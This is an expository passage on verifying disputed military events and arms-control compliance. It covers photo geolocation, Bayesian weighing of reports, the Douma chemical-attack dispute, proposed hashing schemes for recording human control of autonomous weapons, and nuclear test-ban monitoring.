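Investigators can also check a suspect picture against images from sources its publisher does not control. The Washington Post did this with pictures that Iranian state-affiliated news agencies said showed damage to American bases. Its report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), describes the method.

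The reporters geolocated 128 pictures to confirm that each showed the place in its caption. They then laid the pictures over older, sharp images from Planet and current, coarser ones from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The Planet images showed what had stood at each site, and the Sentinel-2 images showed whether it had changed since. The comparison was inconclusive for 19 pictures, which the reporters left out. They verified the other 109 and found no sign of manipulation in any of the 128.

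The Tehran Times fake would have failed at the first step, because it showed Bahrain, not Qatar. A more skilful forger could alter a genuine picture of the right base, but the result would have to match what Sentinel-2 recorded afterwards. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels cover ten metres by ten, so the check is strong for a burnt-out hangar but weaker for a small hole in a roof. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that his team would normally have used up-to-date pictures from American companies. CJR notes that these would have allowed more precision and full confidence that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

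The reporters counted cautiously. Where they had no sharp image of their own, they recorded one damaged structure even if the Iranian image seemed to show several. They left out oil refineries and bases that the United States did not operate. Their total, which includes missile-defence radars, was 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged at 15 US sites by mid-April. Two outside analysts reviewed the work. A military spokesperson disputed experts' description of the damage as extensive, but gave no specifics.

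The total is good evidence of the minimum damage, but not of how accurate Iran's weapons were, because Iran chose which pictures to publish and had little reason to include its misses. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the pictures, said the attacks were precise because there were "no random craters indicating misses", but Iran's selection could also explain why the pictures showed none.

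### Combining reports and interpreting silence

Investigators often have to combine several reports, none of which is conclusive. The usual rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the strength of each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose an investigator thinks a drone is as likely to have hit a village as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A resident then reports the attack, and such a report is three times as likely if the attack happened as if it didn't. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. A second resident, who saw the explosion from another street, gives equally strong evidence, which raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

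If the second resident had only read the first one's message, the second report would add nothing and the probability would stay at 75 per cent. The same is true if two news organisations rely on the same sources, as The Guardian and +972 Magazine did on Lavender. During an internet shutdown, many accounts may come from one person who still has a connection, so investigators need to trace each account back to whoever saw the event.

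The starting odds also matter. If the investigator had first thought the attack only 10 per cent likely, the two independent reports would have raised that to 50 per cent, not 90. People who distrust a government may therefore reasonably remain less convinced than others who see the same evidence, at least until more arrives.

The same rule shows how much weight to give missing evidence. Suppose again that an attack is as likely as not, but nobody has posted a video. In normal times, 20 per cent of real attacks in the area go unfilmed. If there was no attack, there can be no genuine video of one. The missing video is therefore strong evidence against an attack, lowering the odds from 1:1 to 0.2:1, or a probability of about 17 per cent.

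During a shutdown, however, 90 per cent of real attacks might produce no video that outsiders can see. The odds that the attack happened then fall only to 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 47 per cent, so the lack of video is very weak evidence against it.

These percentages are invented, but an investigator could estimate real ones. Radar and seismic sensors can reveal attacks that nobody filmed, so the investigator could take a set of attacks confirmed this way and count how many also appeared in videos. The investigator would need to update the estimate whenever the authorities cut or restored the network.

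### Grades and standards of proof

Airwars sorts incidents by the quality of the reporting. Like most investigators, it does not publish a probability. Its *US Forces in Somalia*, archived in 2025, gives these results for 99 alleged incidents since 2007.

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Reported civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | A force accepted responsibility, or at least two credible sources reported harm and a force had probably or certainly acted nearby | 37 | 91–167 |
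| Weak | A single source reported the harm | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | There are competing claims about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, or another party was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

The US military had confirmed only five civilian deaths. Airwars' estimate of 91 to 167 uses only the top row. Adding the weak reports would raise it to between 180 and 265. A weak report can still be true, especially if only one person in a village was able to report, and a fair report can be less reliable than it looks if its two sources share an informant.

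UN fact-finding missions usually apply the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". According to the UN human rights office, this standard is met when there is enough reliable information, consistent with other material, to persuade an objective and ordinarily prudent observer that the event happened as described. The standard does not correspond to a fixed probability.

The Berkeley Protocol sets rules for handling evidence but no standard of proof. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2020 for investigators who use online material. It advises them to save a post's web address, the page's code, the original media file and any data attached to it, and to record who collected the material and when. It also advises them to compute a hash of the file and work only on copies. The hash lets them show that the file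 has not changed since they saved it, even if the platform later deletes the post.

A hash can show only whether a file has changed since it was collected, so a video that someone altered before posting it will still have a valid hash. Which file is saved also matters. Kouchari posted the unedited versions of his Niloofar Square photographs beside the edited ones and later deleted them. Screenshots survive, but a forensic examiner would much rather have the camera's original files.

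### The dispute over Douma

Physical samples need the same care. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had to assess disputed evidence in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were trying to take from rebels. On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apartment building there. Videos showed bodies with foam around their mouths and a yellow gas cylinder on the building's roof terrace. A second cylinder lay on a bed in another building. Syria and Russia said that rebels had staged the attack.

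The inspectors first reached the site on 21 April, two weeks after the deaths, when Syrian forces and Russian military police already controlled the town. They photographed and sealed their samples, recorded each transfer, and sent them to laboratories approved by the organisation. In March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon, but their mandate did not allow them to say who.

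Two former inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer, wrote in a leaked assessment that it was more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped draft an early version of the report, objected that many samples contained only traces of the chlorine compounds, which could have come from other sources. He added that toxicologists the team consulted in June 2018 had thought the victims' symptoms were inconsistent with chlorine. Both men accused managers of dismissing their concerns. Several former officials, including the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, supported calls for a hearing.

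The organisation replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. It said Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and had not had access to all of its evidence. Whelan had left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. The mission had also asked outside experts in three countries to study the cylinders, and their results supported the view that the cylinders had fallen from above. But the inquiry had examined breaches of confidentiality, not the science, so the reply dealt more with the two men's roles than with their arguments.

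In January 2023, a separate OPCW team with a mandate to identify attackers gave a fuller answer. It investigated possible staging and found no convincing evidence of it. Using ballistic simulations, models of how the gas spread, and new advice from toxicologists, it argued that very high concentrations of chlorine could explain both the deaths and the symptoms. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name.

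Careful custody of the samples confirmed that the laboratories had tested what the inspectors collected. It couldn't show what anyone had done at the site in the two weeks before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors also had to leave the cylinders in Syria. In 2021 the Syrian government reported that an attack had destroyed them, so nobody can now repeat the measurements on the metal.

The organisation published its methods, so outside engineers and chemists could examine the reasoning, although it did not name its outside experts or release all their data. The published evidence supports the 2023 finding considerably more strongly than the theory of staging, which has to explain the damage, the chemistry and the deaths together. The organisation could have made the same case earlier by publishing the dissenting assessments in 2019 and answering them point by point.

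In April 2018 Russia and Syria took witnesses from Douma to The Hague to deny that there had been a chemical attack. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, medical workers who had treated the victims told Agence France-Presse that security officials had pressured them into giving false accounts.

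## Verifying limits on autonomous weapons

The inspectors in Douma were looking for chlorine, which leaves compounds that a laboratory can detect, but a limit on autonomous weapons would require inspectors to verify human decisions. If states agreed that a person must choose every target, inspectors would have to check either that a drone cannot attack without a person's command or that a person gave the command in a particular attack.

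### Why counting drones is not enough

Many arms control treaties work by counting. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them under each other's inspection. The hard part was telling the banned SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one, while both were in their launch canisters. Plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons, some of which pass through the canister, so inspectors held a neutron detector beside it and compared the counts with earlier readings from known missiles.

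The result stayed valid after the inspectors had left, because the Soviet Union could not have turned an SS-25 into an SS-20 overnight.

Suppose a treaty allows a country 1,000 remote-controlled drones and no autonomous ones. Inspectors count 1,000 drones, examine the software on 50 and find that it allows attacks only on an operator's command. That evening a technician uploads a version that lets the drones select their own targets. The count is still correct, and the drones look the same. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, concludes that inspectors can't confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack autonomously. He adds that armed forces would consider an inspection of their control software far too intrusive.

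A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings are visible from outside. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when Altmann wrote, and he did not expect those countries to give them up. Inspectors would also struggle with small commercial quadcopters that soldiers turn into weapons by strapping on explosives. Altmann still thought states could ban autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. That has become harder because Russia has since been testing autonomous drones in combat, and Ukraine reportedly has too.

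The definition that the UN expert group adopted in September 2026 makes verification harder still. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definition depends on what a system is "capable of". Read literally, it includes a drone with the right software even while a person is flying it. An inspector would then have to establish what the drone could do, and a software update can change that.

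The group also dropped an earlier requirement that the parts of such a system be "functionally integrated"; the adopted text refers instead to weapons and technological components "operating together". In a military network, a sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may select it, and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so an inspector at a drone base might see only part of the autonomous weapon.

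### Inspecting only the parts that fire

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assumes that no army will open all its software, and looks for the least an inspector would need to see. He proposes dividing each drone into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. Inspectors assume that AI may control anything in a quarantine zone, and trace the commands that reach the weapon. The drone passes if a command to fire can come only from an operator, through parts that the inspectors have examined, and fails if one could come from a quarantine zone.

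Engineers must keep the zones apart, either by leaving out any physical connection between them or by installing a "checkpoint", a short program that blocks commands from unauthorised sources. A checkpoint might let navigation software pass target coordinates to the weapon but not an order to fire. Its code could be simple enough for an inspector to understand, which is rarely true of image-recognition software.

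The method suits large drones that carry missiles, because flying the drone and releasing a missile are separate actions. They aren't separate for a drone that attacks by diving into its target and exploding, so a checkpoint that lets software steer the drone also lets it attack. Engineers could put the fuse behind the checkpoint, so that the warhead would arm only on an operator's command. But if the operator had to send that command in the last seconds of flight, jamming could block it and leave the warhead unarmed. Armies adopted "last mile" autonomy to prevent jamming from defeating an attack this way.

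Mittelsteadt also proposes looking for AI chips. If the part of a drone that controls its weapon has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control the weapon. He calls the method blunt and recommends it only as a first check, since ordinary processors can also run AI programs, usually more slowly, and may be good enough for a small drone. Finding a chip is just as likely to mislead inspectors, because a drone may use it only to navigate. A treaty could ban the chips from armed drones, but armies facing jammed satellite signals would be reluctant to give up navigation by camera.

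Mittelsteadt suggests ways to detect or hinder software changes after an inspection. Inspectors could record a hash of the approved software and compare it with a hash of the installed software on their next visit. Programmers could scramble the code to make it harder to alter. A sensor fixed to the drone could measure Van Eck radiation, the faint radiation that its electronics give off when a program runs. An unusual pattern could indicate that someone had changed the program.

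Tampered software could report the old hash, so inspectors would have to read the drone's memory with their own equipment. Legitimate updates would also change the hash. If an army updates its drones every month to cope with new jamming and inspectors visit once a year, nearly every hash will differ from the one on file. Each difference would require a new inspection of the code, or at least of the checkpoint.

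Mittelsteadt acknowledges that most existing drones are too interconnected to divide into zones, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. He also acknowledges that passing every command through a checkpoint could slow a weapon down, and that what inspectors learn about the code could help hackers. But he argues that states have accepted expensive changes before. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and was still destroying its stockpile when he wrote, finishing in 2023. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because the stockpile was no longer growing, whereas drone makers keep bringing out new models and would have to build zones into each one.

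### Recording each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes checking after an attack whether a person controlled it, rather than trying to prove in advance that the weapon could not act alone. The scheme assumes a treaty, enforced by an international body, that permits remote-controlled weapons but requires an accountable person to select each target. With Altmann's later additions, the scheme works as follows.

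1. The operator and the commander each hold a physical key containing an identity code. The weapon does not work without these keys.
2. The control console saves a record of each attack. It includes the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the two identity codes.
3. A device at the console computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the attack command. The inventors call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
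4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon.
5. The weapon saves its own record of the attack, and its glass box stores a hash of that record and the time of firing.
6. Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically, check the glass boxes and copy the codes. They could also download them from a national server over a secure channel.
7. Months later, the treaty body chooses an attack and asks for the original records. The state hands them over, and the treaty body computes the hashes again and compares them with its copies.

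The state keeps the video and other data until the last step. Altmann expects the delay to last months, probably not much more than a year. The treaty body could choose attacks at random or because of suspicious evidence, such as a wreck without a receiver or reactions too fast for a person.

The scheme includes two checks on the connection between operator and weapon. The first is whether the command was given before the weapon fired. The second is whether the weapon's glass box contains the console's code, which would show that the console and weapon had been in contact.

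Altmann considers the technical demands small. Armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, and hashing software is in everyday use. He also calls the cost negligible compared with that of developing the weapons. This is plausible for a drone that costs millions of dollars, but less convincing for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and that an army buys by the hundred thousand, because a tamper-resistant box could be among its more expensive parts.

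### What one altered time stamp does

Suppose the attacking army in the grain warehouse case used this scheme. Its record shows that a picture of the van appeared on the operator's screen at 02:39:36 and that the operator approved the attack at 02:39:41. Five seconds looks careless, so before handing over the record, an officer changes the first time to 02:39:06 to make it seem that the operator studied the picture for 35 seconds.

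A toy hash is enough to expose the change. It joins the two times into one long number, divides that number by 9,973 and keeps the remainder.

| Record | Picture shown | Attack approved | Number | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 02:39:36 | 02:39:41 | 023936023941 | 6155 |
| Altered | 02:39:06 | 02:39:41 | 023906023941 | 4939 |

The treaty body copied the code 6155 at its last inspection. It computes 4939 from the record it receives, so it knows that the record has changed. It cannot tell from the codes which part changed or what the original time was.

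A forger could defeat the toy hash by adding 9,973 to the number, which leaves the remainder unchanged. Real hash functions make this kind of forgery impractical. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 letters and digits. The code begins 6b86b273 for a file containing only the digit 1 and d4735e3a for a file containing only the digit 2.

Altmann states that nobody can reconstruct the original information from its hash. That holds for a record containing a long video, but a very short record could be guessed. If a weapon's record gave only the second of firing and one of 100 target numbers, a given day would have 8.64 million possible records. An ordinary computer could hash all of them within minutes and find the match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

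### A true hash of a false record

A matching hash can't show whether a record was true when the glass box sealed it. For example, software could select the target while a soldier pressed a button for the camera. An army could also feed the console a prepared video, or leave the operator's key in place for a whole shift.

Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, but they aim to make the evidence hard to forge. Their scheme makes cheating harder because a forger has to prepare the false record by the time of the attack, without knowing whether the treaty body will ever ask for it. Without the hash, the army could wait for a complaint and then alter only the record in question.

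An army could also leave attacks out of the records by keeping some drones off the treaty body's register and not fitting them with glass boxes. Every code the treaty body had collected would still match its record, so random checks of those codes would never find a violation.

Outsiders' evidence could close some of this gap. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 drone attacks and hides 50 of them. Outsiders document 300 attacks from videos, wrecks and seismic data. If they are as likely to find a hidden attack as any other, about 15 of the 300 would be hidden. If the treaty body asks for the records of 20 attacks from the outsiders' list, it has about a 65 per cent chance of choosing at least one that has no record. With 60 requests, the chance rises to about 97 per cent.

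In practice, an army would try to hide attacks in places with few witnesses, which would lower these chances. It could also claim that the enemy had destroyed a console before the inspectors' visit. A treaty would therefore need to set a deadline for codes to reach the national server, so that the army could not use this excuse for attacks from months before.

Even a complete and truthful record may show very little human control. The five-second approval in the warehouse example would be a real human decision, but the treaty body would have to judge whether it was good enough. Gubrud and Altmann set a demanding standard that requires the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An officer who approved a name from Lavender after 20 seconds would not meet it. The records would at least show outsiders how long each approval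 took, which investigators of present-day attacks usually learn only from leaks.

### When jamming cuts the link after approval

Altmann treats the console's code in the weapon's glass box as proof that a link existed at the time of the attack. That inference needs closer examination for drones that continue on their own when jammed. Suppose an operator marks a truck at 10:00:00, when the drone is a minute's flight away. The drone's glass box might then contain the following.

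| When the link fails | Who chose the target that was hit | Console's code on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 09:59:50, before the operator marks anything | Software | Missing |
| Just after 10:00:00, when the command has arrived but the code has not | The operator | Missing |
| 10:00:05, and the drone follows the marked truck | The operator | Present |
| 10:00:05, and the drone loses the truck and attacks another | Software | Present |

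The presence or absence of a code therefore doesn't establish whether a human or software made the final choice. A stored code shows that the drone was in contact with the console around the time of the command, but not what happened during the remaining 55 seconds.

Engineers could solve part of the problem by putting the command and the code in a single message and making the drone ignore any command that arrives without a code. The second case in the table would then never occur in an honest army. To tell the last two cases apart, the treaty body would need pictures from the end of the flight to compare with the truck on the operator's screen.

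Most drones of this kind explode when they hit, and the pictures are lost with them. Altmann has a separate provision for weapons destroyed in the attack, which would send their information to the control station immediately beforehand. The station would then compute and store both hashes, and the army would not have to recover boxes from wreckage. But jamming interrupts this transmission too, so in the example the control station would have the pictures up to 10:00:05 and none from the final approach. The provision works best for drones on a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

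A memory chip in a strong case might survive the explosion, but it would add weight, and the enemy would often be the one to find it. Altmann writes that the rules for self-destructing weapons still need to be devised.

Negotiators could avoid some of this by defining an attack as human-controlled if a person marked the target and the software only followed it for a limited time, say 60 seconds. The records could show how long the drone flew without a link, and a gap over that limit would justify further questions. The records still could not prove that the drone had kept to the marked target, so the treaty body would have to rely on witnesses and wreckage for that.

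Spoofing is another problem because many devices set their clocks by navigation satellites. If a false signal made a drone's clock three seconds slow, a shot fired one second after the command would appear to have come two seconds before it. This would make an honest army look guilty, and an enemy might send the false signal for that purpose. A glass box with its own accurate clock would be safer.

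### Access and secrecy

Access that reassures the other side can also help it win a war. An inspector who reads a drone's recognition software learns which shapes it detects, and so how to disguise a tank. A video released to prove human control also reveals how well the camera works at night. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off between transparency and security is a main reason arms control is rare.

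States have some grounds to worry that inspections could be used for spying. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, though it also had other reasons for hiding things from them.

One reply is that inspectors can answer a narrow question without seeing everything. The neutron detectors used under the INF Treaty let inspectors tell one missile from another without revealing enough to copy a warhead. Mittelsteadt's zones are meant to work similarly. He expects armies to keep their most secret technology out of the parts open to inspection and to look for their advantage elsewhere. This is easier for a fuel system than for target recognition, where the software that inspectors need to examine may itself be the secret.

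Gubrud and Altmann would have the treaty body hold only hashes until the data has lost its military value, which can take a long time. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is in its fifth year, and a video from last winter may still reveal cameras and tactics that both armies use. Although Gubrud and Altmann write that a stolen database would contain only "strings of gibberish", each hash comes with a time stamp, so a thief could see how many attacks each console had controlled, and when.

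They also suggest that a state could release only selected details. The treaty body cannot check part of a file against a single hash of the whole record, so the state could hash the video, the commands and the identity codes separately, and then hash the list of those three hashes. To prove when the operator gave the command, it would hand over the commands in full and only the hashes of the video and the identity codes. The treaty body could then recompute the final hash without seeing the video, and the state could not later replace the video.

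States also benefit from being able to prove their innocence. After the UN panel's report on the Kargu-2, Turkey could only deny that anyone had used the drone autonomously. Sealed records from the operators would have been much stronger evidence than a denial.

Protecting secrets slows verification. Mittelsteadt cites the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who considered verification effective if it revealed a significant violation "in time to respond effectively". A record released a year after an attack will usually be too late for that. It may still deter commanders who fear being found out, and Mittelsteadt accepts discouraging violations as a second purpose of verification. But such deterrence would be weak protection for a ban on weapons that might decide a war in its first weeks.

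### Where the talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the talks from the first expert meetings in 2014 to eleven guiding principles in 2019 and a draft text from 2024. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed diplomats from every region and found that states' positions varied more than the public argument for and against a treaty suggests.

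A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), deals with military AI more broadly and produces voluntary commitments. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. The declaration encourages testing, clear chains of command and some sharing of information about national oversight, but it does not set up inspections.

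The CCW expert group adopted its report by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to a UN transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. The next step was a mandate to turn the report into a treaty. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed allowing another year. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) noted that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

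The review conference in November had to decide by consensus, which gave each of the 128 member states a veto. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia said existing law was enough. JURIST reported that the conference gave the expert group a mandate to work out an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

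These texts barely cover verification. The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have states review the legality of their own weapons and investigate incidents through "effective internal mechanisms". It encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It provides for no treaty body, no inspections and no records that outsiders could examine. When the group's chair presented the adopted version in September, he listed its main subjects as the definition, the law of war, human control, reducing risks, and accountability, and did not mention verification.

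Supporters of a treaty have also focused on the rules themselves. In its August working paper, the ICRC proposed adding a rule that bans autonomous weapons that target people and a second that restricts autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule would make an investigator's work somewhat simpler. If software selected a petrol station as a target, the attack would break the rule, whatever the army believed about who was using the fuel. The investigator would still have to show that software had selected the target.

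Some limits in the December draft would be easier to check than human control. The draft would have states restrict how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it may make. An army could record these limits before a launch and give a treaty body a hash of the record. If the army later released the record, outsiders could compare the limits with the place and time of each explosion. A drone strike on a building 20 kilometres outside the permitted area would be evidence of a violation, even if outsiders could not inspect the drone's software.

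It is debatable whether a treaty needs verification. Gubrud and Altmann list several bans that states regularly respect without compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. A non-governmental monitor does much of the checking for landmines and cluster munitions. But armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, whereas drones that can finish an attack despite jamming are valuable to both sides in Ukraine, so the temptation to cheat is greater. Violations would also be harder to detect, because code is much harder to recognise than a landmine.

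The lack of verification could also block ratification. In the United States a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and doubts about verification were a major point of dispute when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used such doubts as a pretext for opposing a treaty they did not want. He found it striking that verification had played such a small part in the talks on autonomous weapons.

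Altmann suggests that states could try the recording scheme before any treaty exists. They would give their hashes to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic. Researchers could build glass boxes and test them in simulations without access to real weapons. He also wants a systematic study of how a state might cheat. That study should include jammed one-way drones, because the scheme records least for these weapons.

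## Observing tests and the training of military AI

Records of attacks can reveal a violation only after an army has used a weapon. Outsiders can sometimes learn about a weapon earlier, while its makers are still testing it. They have the most experience detecting nuclear explosions, which shake the ground far beyond the test site. Missile tests can also reveal a lot if the launching country lets others read the missile's signals, but tests of military AI reveal much less than either.

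### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or at sea, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In March The Harvard Crimson reported the American view that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

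In 1960 the Americans suggested 20 inspections a year, and by February 1963 they had come down to seven, according to TIME. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three and said more would amount to spying. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes a misunderstanding that made matters worse. After two informal conversations without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed that the US negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained he had said eight to ten.

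Neither three nor seven inspections would have guaranteed catching a cheat. If five of 100 ambiguous tremors in a year were secret tests, and inspectors chose which tremors to visit at random, three inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But no calculation can show whether either chance is high enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the figures of three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

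Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, based a proposed compromise on where Soviet earthquakes occurred. About three quarters were in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. His *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* proposed a five-year quota of 15 inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union and another 10 in the Kurils alone. Khrushchev would have conceded an average of only three a year for the country as a whole, but the Americans could have made up to seven in a single year, four anywhere and three in the Kurils.

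On 15 July, however, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

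### A monitoring network before a treaty

In 1976 scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts. Before governments had agreed on a full test ban, the group designed a system for exchanging seismic data and ran international trials of it with real stations in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Daley credits the group with two decades of work on ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. When the treaty opened for signature in 1996, negotiators already had evidence of what such a network could detect.

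The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), now has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Besides seismometers, they include underwater microphones for explosions at sea and detectors for infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, which are the only direct evidence that an explosion was nuclear. The network can currently identify nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

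The organisation still can't send inspectors, because nine more countries must first ratify the treaty. They include the United States and China, which have both signed it.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by "decoupling". Decoupling means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding ground. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that another US official later gave the time as 09:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75.

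The CTBTO said on the day of the accusation that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. Eleven days later it said it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18. They were far too weak for the CTBTO to assess their cause with confidence. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation did not mention them at first. The two statements are compatible, because a real tremor may lack the recognisable features of an explosion.

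NORSAR, the Norwegian institute whose researchers tracked explosions in Ukraine, estimated the tremor's size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, according to Osugi. A decoupled explosion could have been much larger. A 2012 US National Academies report cited by Liang found that decoupling could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock, and by 70 in the best recorded case in salt. The true yield could therefore have been 60 to 600 tonnes in rock, or as much as 1,050 tonnes in salt. This calculation assumes the tremor was an explosion, so it can't be evidence of one.

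The sources also differ on the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the test site suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang points out that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock. Salt at the surface does not prove that a thick layer exists at the depth of a test.

An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mostly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake's sideways slip produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR found strong compressional waves, which fit an explosion. But it had good data from only one station, in Kazakhstan, and a natural earthquake can look the same from a single direction. Ben Dando of NORSAR said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that "we can't really confirm or deny" a test.

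The location is also inconclusive. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. But signals this weak give only a rough position. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. China could still have used another part of the site, or a tunnel that showed no sign of the test from above.

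More sensitive analysis finds more events that need explaining. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for signals that resembled earlier tremors in the region. This method can find weak signals that would be missed by a standard detector, which looks for a sudden jump in energy. Kitov found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin listed only one. Most happened during working hours, which suggests mining. Kitov did not know the alleged test's exact time and did not identify any of the events as a test. An automatic program produced the list, so analysts would still have to check it.

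China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) quotes ambassador Li Song, who treated the CTBTO's first statement as proof that the accusation was false. The statement could not prove this, because the CTBTO's network can identify only tests above about 500 tonnes and cannot rule out a smaller one. The United States has not released the intelligence behind its claim, so the public evidence doesn't establish that a test took place. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, adds that US analysts could have misread a conventional explosion or a permitted experiment without a nuclear chain reaction.

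If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked for an inspection. Inspectors would have had to arrive quickly, because the most useful radioactive gases decay within weeks or months. Inspectors who arrived now would have to drill for longer-lived debris, after first working out where to look.

On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the experiment imitated the method the United States accuses China of using. A week later CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cited a CNN report that China had first suggested visits to each other's nuclear sites. China's foreign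 ministry denied that it was discussing them, according to the Russian outlet Vesti.ru.

### What a test missile transmits

A missile is usually destroyed or lost at sea during a test flight, so its engineers have it send measurements by radio as it flies. These measurements, called telemetry, include acceleration, engine pressure, temperature and the moments when stages separate. Other countries can record them with antennas on ships, aircraft and the ground.

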